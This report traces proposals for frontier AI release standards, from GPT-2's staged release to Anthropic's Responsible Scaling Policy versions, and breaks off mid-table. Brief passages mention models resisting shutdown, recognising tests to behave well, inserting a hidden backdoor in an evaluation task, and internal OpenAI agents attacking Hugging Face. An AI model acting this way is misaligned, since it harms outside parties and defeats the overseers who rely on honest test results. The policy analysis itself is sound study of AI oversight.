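# Technical standards for frontier AI release decisions: what was proposed, and how usable it became

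## What a release standard has to contain

A release standard for frontier AI is a shared, written set of requirements and test methods for deciding whether a developer may make a new model available, to whom, and with what protections. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Such models may help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and they may take harmful actions that their developers did not intend. AI safety researchers, companies and public bodies have proposed specifications, thresholds and decision rules for these models since 2019, but none had become an agreed standard by June 2026. That month, the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports, and then asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its newest model, GPT-5.6.

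The two companies had no list of conditions to satisfy. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that month in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist and former head of mission alignment, blamed the AI safety community, which he said had failed to produce "off-the-shelf decision-making guidelines" that a government could adopt. Adrien Ecoffet, another AI researcher, asked why the blame should fall mainly on people who had at least tried. Achiam granted that people had proposed standards, but said that none was unified and that the companies' own safety frameworks, their published policies on how they test for severe risks and respond to them, came closest. Achiam has since left OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*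 (2026).

Achiam concedes that proposals existed, so the remaining questions are whether an official could have used any of them and, if so, why none did. Some of the evidence favours Ecoffet. In *Government control of AI has begun*, Hashim faults legislators who moved too slowly and figures in the Trump administration who dismissed the idea of regulation altogether. Ball adds in Hyperdimensional that staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's own AI testing body, reportedly spent much of the period under a stop-work order, so the agency might have been unable to apply even a finished standard. But Ball also held that no one quite knows how to write an excellent account of what good AI safety looks like, and that only experience with real users would teach it. This supports Achiam's view that a usable standard was missing, though it weakens the case for blaming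 anyone for its absence.

It also matters who counts as "the AI safety community". The phrase usually covers researchers who study how to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, whether at universities, in companies' safety teams, or at nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. Journalists extend it to advocacy groups. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* credits Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI with helping to defeat a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Achiam's charge is harder to answer if the community includes only outside groups, because company safety teams helped produce the frameworks he ranked highest. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, defends people who warn about AI but accepts that many well-funded groups are working to spread the message. That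 funding counts only weakly against Ecoffet, because money spent on persuasion does not pay for developing test protocols.

### What a release decision covers

In a release decision, a developer chooses whether to make a model available, when, to whom, and with what safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as filters against misuse, limits on access, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Developers often widen access in steps, a practice called staged deployment. Fortune (2025) describes it as giving a model to a small group of internal testers and assessing the results before releasing it to more users. Each step is a separate release decision, and a standard may cover only some of them.

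Use by the developer's own staff comes first. It is easy to overlook because no customer is involved, but it carries its own risks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model trained for long-running tasks, saw failures that its existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and paused access. It then built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited use. Staff use can also harm outsiders. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how AI agents running inside OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. A rule that applies only from public launch would not have covered either case.

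The next group is trusted partners, which are outside organisations that the developer or a government selects. OpenAI gave a small set of US companies access to GPT-5.6 in June and opened it to the public on 9 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. Early access lets defenders work with a model before attackers have it. It also means someone has to choose who benefits, and Ball objected that those chosen would tend to be organisations that already hold economic and political power.

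Public access usually means that anyone can use the model through an app or a programming interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, tighten a filter, close an account or withdraw the model. Companies have disagreed about how far to rely on these controls. Earlier in 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks, and its ability to carry out a cyberattack appeared close to that of Anthropic's Mythos. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* contrasts Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from the public with OpenAI's decision to release a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone and rely on safeguards to block the most dangerous uses. There was no shared standard that outsiders could use to judge whether either choice was wrong.

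The last kind of release is open weights, where the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what they do, and can retrain it to remove its refusals. The developer can take down the original file but cannot delete the copies or add later safeguards to them. Testing before an open release therefore has to account for how a hostile user might alter the model, including with techniques that do not yet exist. Theft of the weights has the same effect, so protecting them matters even for a model that the developer never means to publish.

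A release standard has to state whether it limits a model's total risk or its marginal risk, which is the risk its release adds to what is possible without it. If an openly available model can already do what a new model does, the new model's marginal risk may be small even where its total risk is large. Transformer reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for publishing its models' weights, put its V4 model only three to six months behind the leading frontier models.

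### Specification, standard, threshold, guideline and law

People in this debate often use these five words loosely, and some of the disagreement between Achiam and Ecoffet comes from that.

A specification states what a system must or must not do, precisely enough that someone can check whether it complies. "The model must refuse every request on this list of 500" is a specification, while "The model must be safe" is too vague to be one. A model could still refuse all 500 requests and be dangerous. A standard is broader because it also includes the methods for testing its requirements, described so that two laboratories applying it to the same model should reach the same verdict.

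A threshold is a line at which something changes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body of frontier developers, describes thresholds as predefined notions of risk that show when further action is warranted. There are several sorts, and they measure different things:

- A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as useful help towards a biological weapon, at which set safeguards become necessary.
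- A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a decision-maker will accept. It usually applies to residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.
- A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), above which rules apply.

Capability thresholds are the most common kind in company frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published frontier safety policies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The policies in METR's original 2024 comparison all used capability thresholds and set out tests for whether a model was approaching one. Many of these policies rest on if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards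 will be in place or work will stop. These commitments are the best evidence for Achiam's remark that company frameworks come closest, since they tie a measurement to a consequence. But the policies also support his complaint, because the twelve companies have no standard in common and each can revise its own policy.

A guideline is advice that a developer can depart from without breaking a rule, even if it is detailed and well founded. Achiam asked for "guidelines", but a government that wants something ready-made for deciding cases needs the test methods and pass marks of a standard, plus a rule for what to do with the result.

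A law can be binding without containing a standard. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Yet Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that nothing sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Conversely, engineers' associations write detailed standards that bind nobody until a legislature adopts them or a customer puts them in a contract.

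### Five tests of a usable standard

An official who has to decide on a release next week can put five questions to any proposal.

- Scope: which models does it cover, and which kinds of release?
- Measurement: which test must someone run, and how?
- Pass mark: what result is good enough?
- Consequence: what must happen after a fail?
- Outside verification: can someone who does not work for the developer check the result?

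The rules for pressure vessels, the steel tanks that hold steam or compressed gas, answer all five. In the United States the main standard is the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Its basic rules for unfired vessels generally apply above 15 pounds per square inch (psi), with listed exceptions such as very narrow vessels. That is the scope. For the measurement, the manufacturer normally fills the finished vessel with water and raises the pressure to at least

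test pressure = 1.3 × maximum working pressure × (strength of the metal at test temperature ÷ strength at working temperature).

A vessel rated for 200 psi, in a metal equally strong at the test and design temperatures, must therefore withstand 260 psi. The manufacturer then lowers the pressure to no less than 200 psi, and an inspector examines the joints and connections. The vessel passes if none of them leaks, though the inspector may also reject it if it has visibly bent out of shape. If it fails, the manufacturer must repair and retest it, and may not stamp it with the ASME mark until it passes. In states that have adopted the Code into law, an owner generally cannot install an unstamped vessel. The inspector works for an independent inspection agency, often an insurer, and signs the vessel's papers alongside the manufacturer.

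The boiler rules developed gradually. Massachusetts passed its boiler law in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people, and ASME's first code followed in the next decade. The factor in the formula was 1.5 until it changed in 1999. This history fits Ball's view that good rules come from experience well, but a regulator of frontier AI would not want to rely on fatal accidents for that experience.

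The comparison also has limits. A vessel's maker knows its purpose and rated pressure, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent rating. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which draws on case studies from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, argues that such models can pose threats through their underlying capabilities whatever their intended use. A model also faces adversaries, who will look for a request that gets past its filters, while a vessel does not. Finally, a vessel stays the same after inspection, whereas Ball expects that developers may one day update a model's weights daily or hourly, perhaps differently for each user, which would make it unclear exactly what had passed. These differences make an AI standard harder to write, but it still needs an answer to each of the five questions.

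By contrast, the rule "do not release dangerous models" fails every test, though almost everyone in the debate would agree with it. Its scope is unclear, because it leaves open which models it covers and whether staff use counts as release. It specifies no measurement. It also has no pass mark, since "dangerous" sets neither an amount of harm nor a baseline for comparison. A developer whose model failed would not know whether to add safeguards, limit the model to partners or abandon it, nor who could later lift the ban. Outsiders could not verify compliance, because two honest inspectors could examine the same model and disagree, with no way to settle the matter. Anthropic and OpenAI could both have claimed to obey this rule when they made opposite choices about Mythos and GPT-5.5.

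A regulator could repair the sentence. Suppose it applied to any model trained with more than a stated amount of computation. A government laboratory would switch off the model's safeguards and give it 50 attempts at a named cyberattack exercise. If the model completed the exercise even once, the developer could release it only to approved partners until its safeguards passed a second named test, also run by the laboratory. This version answers all five questions, but each answer can be disputed. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, for example, defends compute thresholds as the best tool for reducing the burden of regulation, while Ball replies that a capability which takes huge computing resources today will take far less within 18 months.

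The number of attempts matters just as much. If a model succeeds on average in one attempt out of 20, and the attempts are independent, it will pass a single-attempt test 95% of the time but a 50-attempt test only about 8% of the time (0.95^50). A standard that names the exercise but not the number of attempts therefore lets whoever runs the test largely determine the result. There is also no agreed way to decide whether one success in 50 is the right threshold. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) notes that thresholds already play a key part in regulation and risk management standards, but that it remains unclear which ones would be appropriate and how to set them.

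## GPT-2's staged release and the first proposals, 2019 to mid-2023

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, that could write several coherent paragraphs on a given topic. The company published a much smaller version but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses that worried the company, including fake news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision to withhold the full model an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

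### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explained that the gaps gave OpenAI time to study each size before releasing the next, and gave everyone else time to prepare.

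Between releases, OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They sorted potential attackers by skill into curious amateurs, programmers able to build a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state-backed hackers. They found some talk of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, but no sign that the people talking had the skills or plans to act. This is weak evidence about state-backed hackers, who seldom plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out activity by such groups.

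Four outside research groups studied the larger models under agreements with OpenAI. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 on extremist writing and obtained consistent propaganda for four ideologies. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. Out of 10, the average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI wrote in November that the small increase between the last two made it "more inclined" to release the full model.

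OpenAI also built a detector, which recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. In August, the company had written that a working detection system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The difference matters because most text online is human-written. If one article in 100 were machine-written and a detector erred 5% of the time in each direction, then out of 10,000 articles it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so about five flags in six would be wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that its detector was not good enough to use alone, but still released the full model.

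### Why no release had a pass mark

OpenAI never announced which result would stop the next release. In May it listed factors it had considered, such as how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how soon others might replicate the model, and how much demand there was for good uses. It did not say how much each factor counted. In August it wrote that a partner's finding or malicious use could change its plan, but it did not say what kind of finding or how much misuse would be enough.

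Without a rule, similar evidence could support opposite conclusions. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times. It wrote that such results made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models, but the same post announced the release of the 774-million-parameter model. In November, it was reassured that credibility had risen only a little since that model. This is an argument from marginal risk, with OpenAI's own previous release as the baseline. Its weakness is that a developer that moves in small enough steps can justify each one while the total risk keeps growing.

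Solaiman and colleagues had nothing firmer because, they said, they had found it difficult to weigh harms and benefits before publication. They saw an urgent need for "principled decision-making frameworks". They also did not know how to compare two models' potential for misuse. GROVER, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, wrote believable news more reliably than GPT-2, but GPT-2's broader training might have made it easier to misuse in other ways. Withholding GPT-2 also protected the public less and less as other developers replicated it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so.

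A pass mark set in 2019 might also have measured the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how the company stopped hundreds of people who tried to misuse GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. OpenAI had prepared for political disinformation, but many of these people wanted other things, such as spam for dubious medical products or racist role-play. OpenAI had also capped the length of the model's outputs because it expected long misleading articles, and later found that the cap had little effect on violations. This supports Ball's point that good rules come from experience with real users.

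### The dispute over GPT-2

Researchers disagreed over whether OpenAI had taken a smart precaution or staged a publicity stunt (MIT Technology Review, *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Howard reported that most academics in the field suspected hype. Howard, who had helped develop the techniques behind such models, took the danger seriously but could not decide whether OpenAI should publish. Howard estimated that anyone could reproduce GPT-2 for about $100,000, so withholding it would give people at least a couple of months to prepare. It would not stop a foreign government that wanted to sway an election, and it would also keep the model from people who might build defences.

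The EFF, a digital-rights group, objected to how OpenAI withheld GPT-2, whether or not the decision itself was right. It argued that hinting at dangers without backing them up carries its own risks. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research could not progress sustainably unless developers considered how people might misuse their models.

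OpenAI later moved towards its critics' view of the GPT-2 release. *How we think about safety and alignment*, published by the company in early 2025, attributed its "outsized caution" over GPT-2 to an old belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, would arrive in a sudden jump. OpenAI now favoured iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a system, learns from how people use it and improves the safeguards. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Miles Brundage, who took part in the GPT-2 decision and later headed policy research at OpenAI, rejected this account. Brundage replied that OpenAI had already practised iterative deployment by releasing GPT-2 step by step and sharing lessons each time, and that none of the caution depended on expecting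 a jump.

The documents from 2019 support Brundage, though he co-wrote several of them. They cite the risk of misuse and the need for publication norms as reasons for the delay. Brundage also complained that the new account placed the burden of proof on those who urge caution. Where there is no pass mark, that burden can decide the outcome, because the side with the burden loses whenever the evidence is inconclusive.

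Staged release continued, but without common rules. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by Stanford researchers, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering result. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) still found no standard time frame for the stages. In *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, Constantin (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, a co-author of the GPT-2 announcement who now runs Anthropic, said his company held Mythos back for four months.

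### Standards bodies, publication norms and joint principles

Two months after the GPT-2 announcement, Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, urged AI safety researchers to work in the formal bodies that write international standards. Researchers could join the committees directly, or draft a standard elsewhere and bring it to a body later. Cihon argued that shared standards could build trust between rival countries and laboratories and keep them focused on safety, and that treaties, national laws and government purchasing rules could then spread the standards. But Cihon also argued that market forces alone would not produce standards for basic research, because customers ask for products that work together and seldom ask how a laboratory ran its experiments.

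Cihon's report gives Achiam some support, because someone in the safety community had called for this work seven years before the government needed the result. However, Cihon mostly proposed where to write standards and left their content to others. Formal standards bodies have since written AI standards, but *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that people who agreed that standards are important for frontier safety often didn't make clear which type they meant.

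OpenAI took the question GPT-2 had raised about publication to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, academics and civil society groups, and they began work on publication norms in June 2019. This work led to the Partnership's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It asked researchers to discuss the likely consequences of their work in their papers, and research leaders to review those consequences earlier. It also proposed that conferences and journals judge how seriously authors had engaged with the consequences, and that a separate panel of experts consider papers that posed significant risks. The panel might redact a paper, stage its release or give only vetted people access to the code.

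The panel had no criterion to apply because, as the Partnership on AI acknowledged, the field did not agree on what counts as risky research. The organisation suggested sorting research into risk levels similar to biosafety levels, which set the precautions a laboratory must take with a given microbe. Anthropic used that analogy in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. Publication norms came to matter less for release decisions as companies sold access to their models instead of publishing the weights. OpenAI had begun selling access in June 2020.

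In *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which sold access to their language models, recommended that providers publish usage rules and enforce them with filters, rate limits and monitoring. They also advised providers to document known weaknesses and consult widely. They recommended "comprehensive model evaluation" but named no tests and described no result that should prevent a release. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Percy Liang of Stanford supported the statement, though Liang also called for "more detailed principles and community norms". Usage rules and filters have since become routine, while several companies address severe risks in separate safety frameworks.

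### Tests for dangerous capabilities

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) came much closer to a release standard. Its 21 authors, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed that developers run two types of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model could cause extreme harm, for example by attacking computer systems or helping someone build a weapon. Alignment evaluations measure whether it tends to act harmfully, for example by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that nobody gave it. The authors defined extreme harm as damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

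The developer would use the results to make decisions about training and deployment. Before a large training run, it would test smaller models and try to forecast what the larger one could do. It would repeat the tests during the run, and "sufficiently concerning" results would justify a pause. The developer could then change the training method or train a weaker model. Before deployment, outside researchers and auditors would also test the model. The developer would widen access gradually as evidence of safety accumulated.

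Shevlane and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb rather than a pass mark. A developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that it is misused or misaligned. The developer would then need "very strong" controls against misuse and equally strong assurance about the model's behaviour before deploying it. Under this assumption, a developer cannot excuse a dangerous capability by pointing to its customers' good intentions. But the rule does not settle which capabilities are sufficient for extreme harm. Two careful evaluators could disagree about, for example, a model that completes six of the ten steps in a simulated attack on a power grid.

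The authors also warned against trusting the tests too much. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance, so an early test would have underrated it. A model that recognises a test might behave well to pass. If a developer trains a model on the tests themselves, the scores stop measuring risk, a problem the authors compared to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Tests can also miss a problem, as happened in 2026 with the long-running model that OpenAI gave to its staff. The company saw this as further support for iterative deployment.

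Company frameworks later made capability evaluations their main test. In 2025, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* was still advising evaluators to start from the decision at hand, work out which capabilities a plausible attack would require, and set the threshold at which those capabilities become dangerous, a step Shevlane and colleagues had left open.

Experts already agreed on the general approach. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues sent a survey to 92 experts in AI companies, academia and civil society. The 51 who responded rated their agreement with 50 statements about what companies building AGI should do. For each of five practices, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly: risk assessment before deployment, dangerous-capability evaluations, third-party audits, safety restrictions on use, and red teaming, in which testers attack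 a model to find its weaknesses.

The near-unanimity is striking, even though the 41 experts who did not respond may have been less enthusiastic. But the agreement covered only practices, not test methods or pass marks. Two experts could both strongly agree that companies should run dangerous-capability evaluations, even if one would block a release after a single success in 50 attempts at a cyberattack exercise and the other would tolerate 25. Schuett and colleagues hoped that their list would help others develop standards. Several of the practices did enter company frameworks, but the companies had to choose the tests and thresholds themselves.

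### The five tests in mid-2023

Cihon's report and the expert survey did not set out rules for releasing a model. The other four efforts compare as follows.

| | Scope | Measurement | Pass mark | Consequence of a fail | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's staged release | One model in four sizes | Credibility ratings, detection rates, forum monitoring | None | Possible delay, at OpenAI's discretion | Four partners that OpenAI chose |
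| Partnership on AI | AI research, mainly at publication | Expert review, with no set method | None | Redaction, staged release or restricted code | Reviewers at conferences and journals |
| Joint practices of 2022 | Large language models, mainly those behind a programming interface | Evaluation, with no named test | None | None for the release itself | None |
| Shevlane and colleagues | Frontier models, from training to staff use and public release | Nine dangerous capabilities plus alignment, with few finished tests | "Sufficiently concerning", undefined | Pause, retraining, or restricted or refused deployment | External researchers and auditors |

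An official deciding on a release in mid-2023 could have taken a list of capabilities from Shevlane and colleagues and ordered an outside evaluation. Before the wider release of GPT-4 and Claude, ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, had already tested both models for the ability to spread and sustain themselves. But the official would have had to come up with the passing threshold, and only a few groups had any experience running such tests.

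## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

By mid-2023, evaluators could run some tests for dangerous capabilities, but developers had no rule for responding to a bad result. In September, ARC Evals, which became the independent nonprofit METR later that year, proposed that each developer publish such rules in a responsible scaling policy. The policy would state which capabilities the developer could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop training or deploying stronger models until those protections improved. METR wanted every policy to cover limits on capability, protections, early-warning tests, the response to a model that crosses a limit, and accountability to outsiders. An official would ask for much the same, but METR left each company to decide the specifics.

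Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who had helped develop the idea, called these promises if-then commitments. In Karnofsky's usual example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that customers cannot easily get that help from it. People who disagree about whether such a model will ever exist can still agree on the rule, and the developer does not pay for safeguards before it needs them. Karnofsky later listed the goals as making companies work urgently on safeguards, trying out practices that could become regulation, and building agreement about the risks. Looking back on its own policy, Anthropic (2026) described similar hopes, along with the hope of working with governments on safeguards too demanding for one company.

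Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its proposal.

### Version 1.0

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled on biosafety levels: the more dangerous the model, the stricter the containment.

| Level | What a model can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that poses a meaningful risk of catastrophe (a chess program, for example) | None in particular |
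| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous capabilities, but adds little to what a search engine offers | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, basic security |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or shows low-level autonomy | Security against non-state attackers, and no release if expert red-teamers find a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse |
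| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic placed its Claude models at ASL-2 and promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

The testing rules were unusually specific. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold, and at least every three months to catch improvements made after training. It would set its warning line below the dangerous level, leaving a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. A model that narrowly missed the warning line could grow fourfold before its next test and still fall short of the dangerous level. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 in early 2024, the model would have reached the warning line for autonomy if it had succeeded in at least 10% of attempts on at least half of a short list of tasks, which included adding a hidden backdoor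 to another language model.

If a model reached ASL-3 before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release until they were. It made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

Precise rules made it possible to catch breaches. Anthropic (2026) reports that its review of the first year under the policy found that one round of tests had finished three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step, and the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk. It was probably right about the three days, but a weakly prompted test can miss a capability altogether, as had happened with GPT-3.

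Anthropic responded by loosening the rules. Version 2.0, from October 2024, extended the three-month interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer, because the company did not think the science of evaluation could support a precise figure. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough below each threshold. Version 2.1, from March 2025, dropped the promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below. Less than two months later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 while ASL-4 was still largely undefined.

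### How Anthropic decided on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The policy required Anthropic to show that the model was unlikely to be able to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic could not show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed that capability threshold.

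The most telling test was a trial with human participants, which Anthropic described in the system card, a report published with the model. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders gave the internet-only group's plans an average score of 25% and the Opus 4 group's plans an average of 63%. Anthropic divided the second score by the first to get an uplift of 2.53. It believed that an uplift of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk, and 2.8 or less would mean minimal risk.

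Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was below the threshold of 2.8, but each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the uplift could have been as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12). Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to the threshold to rule the capability out. It was also concerned that the model's knowledge of dangerous biology had kept improving across a range of tests. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, with an uplift of about 1.7, stayed at ASL-2.

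The company stressed that it was acting as a precaution and had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It then applied two sets of safeguards:

- Against misuse, it ran classifiers, which are separate models that read requests and answers as they are written and block dangerous material about these weapons. It backed them up with later monitoring, payments to outsiders who found ways past the filters, and exemptions for vetted users.
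- Against theft of the weights, it put more than 100 security controls in place. Access to the weights needed a second person's approval, and limits on how fast data could leave the servers would make it hard to copy the weights out unnoticed.

Anthropic also ran follow-up tests, from which it concluded that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4.

This case is the best evidence that an if-then commitment can work. Anthropic set the threshold before the model existed, and when the test result was inconclusive, the policy already specified what to do. The safeguards were ready on release day because the policy had given staff a reason to build them, and Anthropic had published its plans for them in October 2024.

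However, Anthropic both wrote the rule and judged its own compliance. Eight days before the release, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protecting the weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that theft by employees mattered little to this threat, because a way around the filters could give far more people the model's help. That may be right, but an outside standards body would probably not have relaxed a requirement a week before its first use.

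In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its safeguard classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* put the number of unfiltered chats at 133 million. Testing whether the classifiers resist attack would not have caught this, because they were not running on those chats.

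### Version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its main explanation was that thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such long studies finished.

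Ambiguity was only part of the reason for the rewrite, since version 2.2 already had a rule for ambiguous cases, which Anthropic had followed with Opus 4. That rule was practical at ASL-3 but might not have been at higher levels, where Anthropic thought the safeguards might be impossible without collective action. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act together. But it wrote that doubts about whether its models had crossed one had weakened the case for joint action, and that federal policy had turned towards competitiveness.

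Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates Anthropic's own plans, which do not depend on what other developers do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. One of its four thresholds is automated research and development, the point at which AI could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer at this point make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not misuse the model or steal its weights to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans are more modest. It intends to pursue ambitious security research, keep complete records of its AI development, test Claude's behaviour systematically, improve its internal red-teaming and publish reports. Anthropic states that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

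The company sets its own goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and publicly grades its progress, but the goals are not binding. Some are good tests of safety, such as the goal of finding ways past Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this goal in October, ahead of the January 2027 target, after comparing an automated system with several months of bounty results. Other goals are weaker tests of safety. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) lists writing an internal report on data retention as a completed goal.

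Anthropic must publish Risk Reports every three to six months. Each report describes what its models can do, how those models might cause a catastrophe, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument about misaligned models into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This resembles a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A Risk Report must also state the total risk plainly, even where Anthropic relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead. In that case, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in Anthropic's governance, as well as from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who normally decide.

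An outside expert has to review a Risk Report only if a model has reached the automated R&D threshold and the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. Anthropic's officers and governing bodies decide whether each condition is met. The reviewer, who must have no financial interest in the company, publishes the findings.

An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the promise to pause. It covers three situations:

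- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model at the automated R&D threshold and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every rival at that threshold can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.
- If a rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

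The appendix leaves out the case that seems most likely, in which several companies are in a close race and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. This is a serious argument about marginal risk, but every company in the race could make it at the same time.

### From version 3.1 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. The changelog in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the changes in version 3.1 as mostly clarifications, but later versions revised two of the four thresholds.

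| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | Defined the automated R&D threshold by the pace of AI progress instead of researchers' productivity, and stated that Anthropic may pause even when no rule requires it |
| 3.2 (29 April) | Let the Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers |
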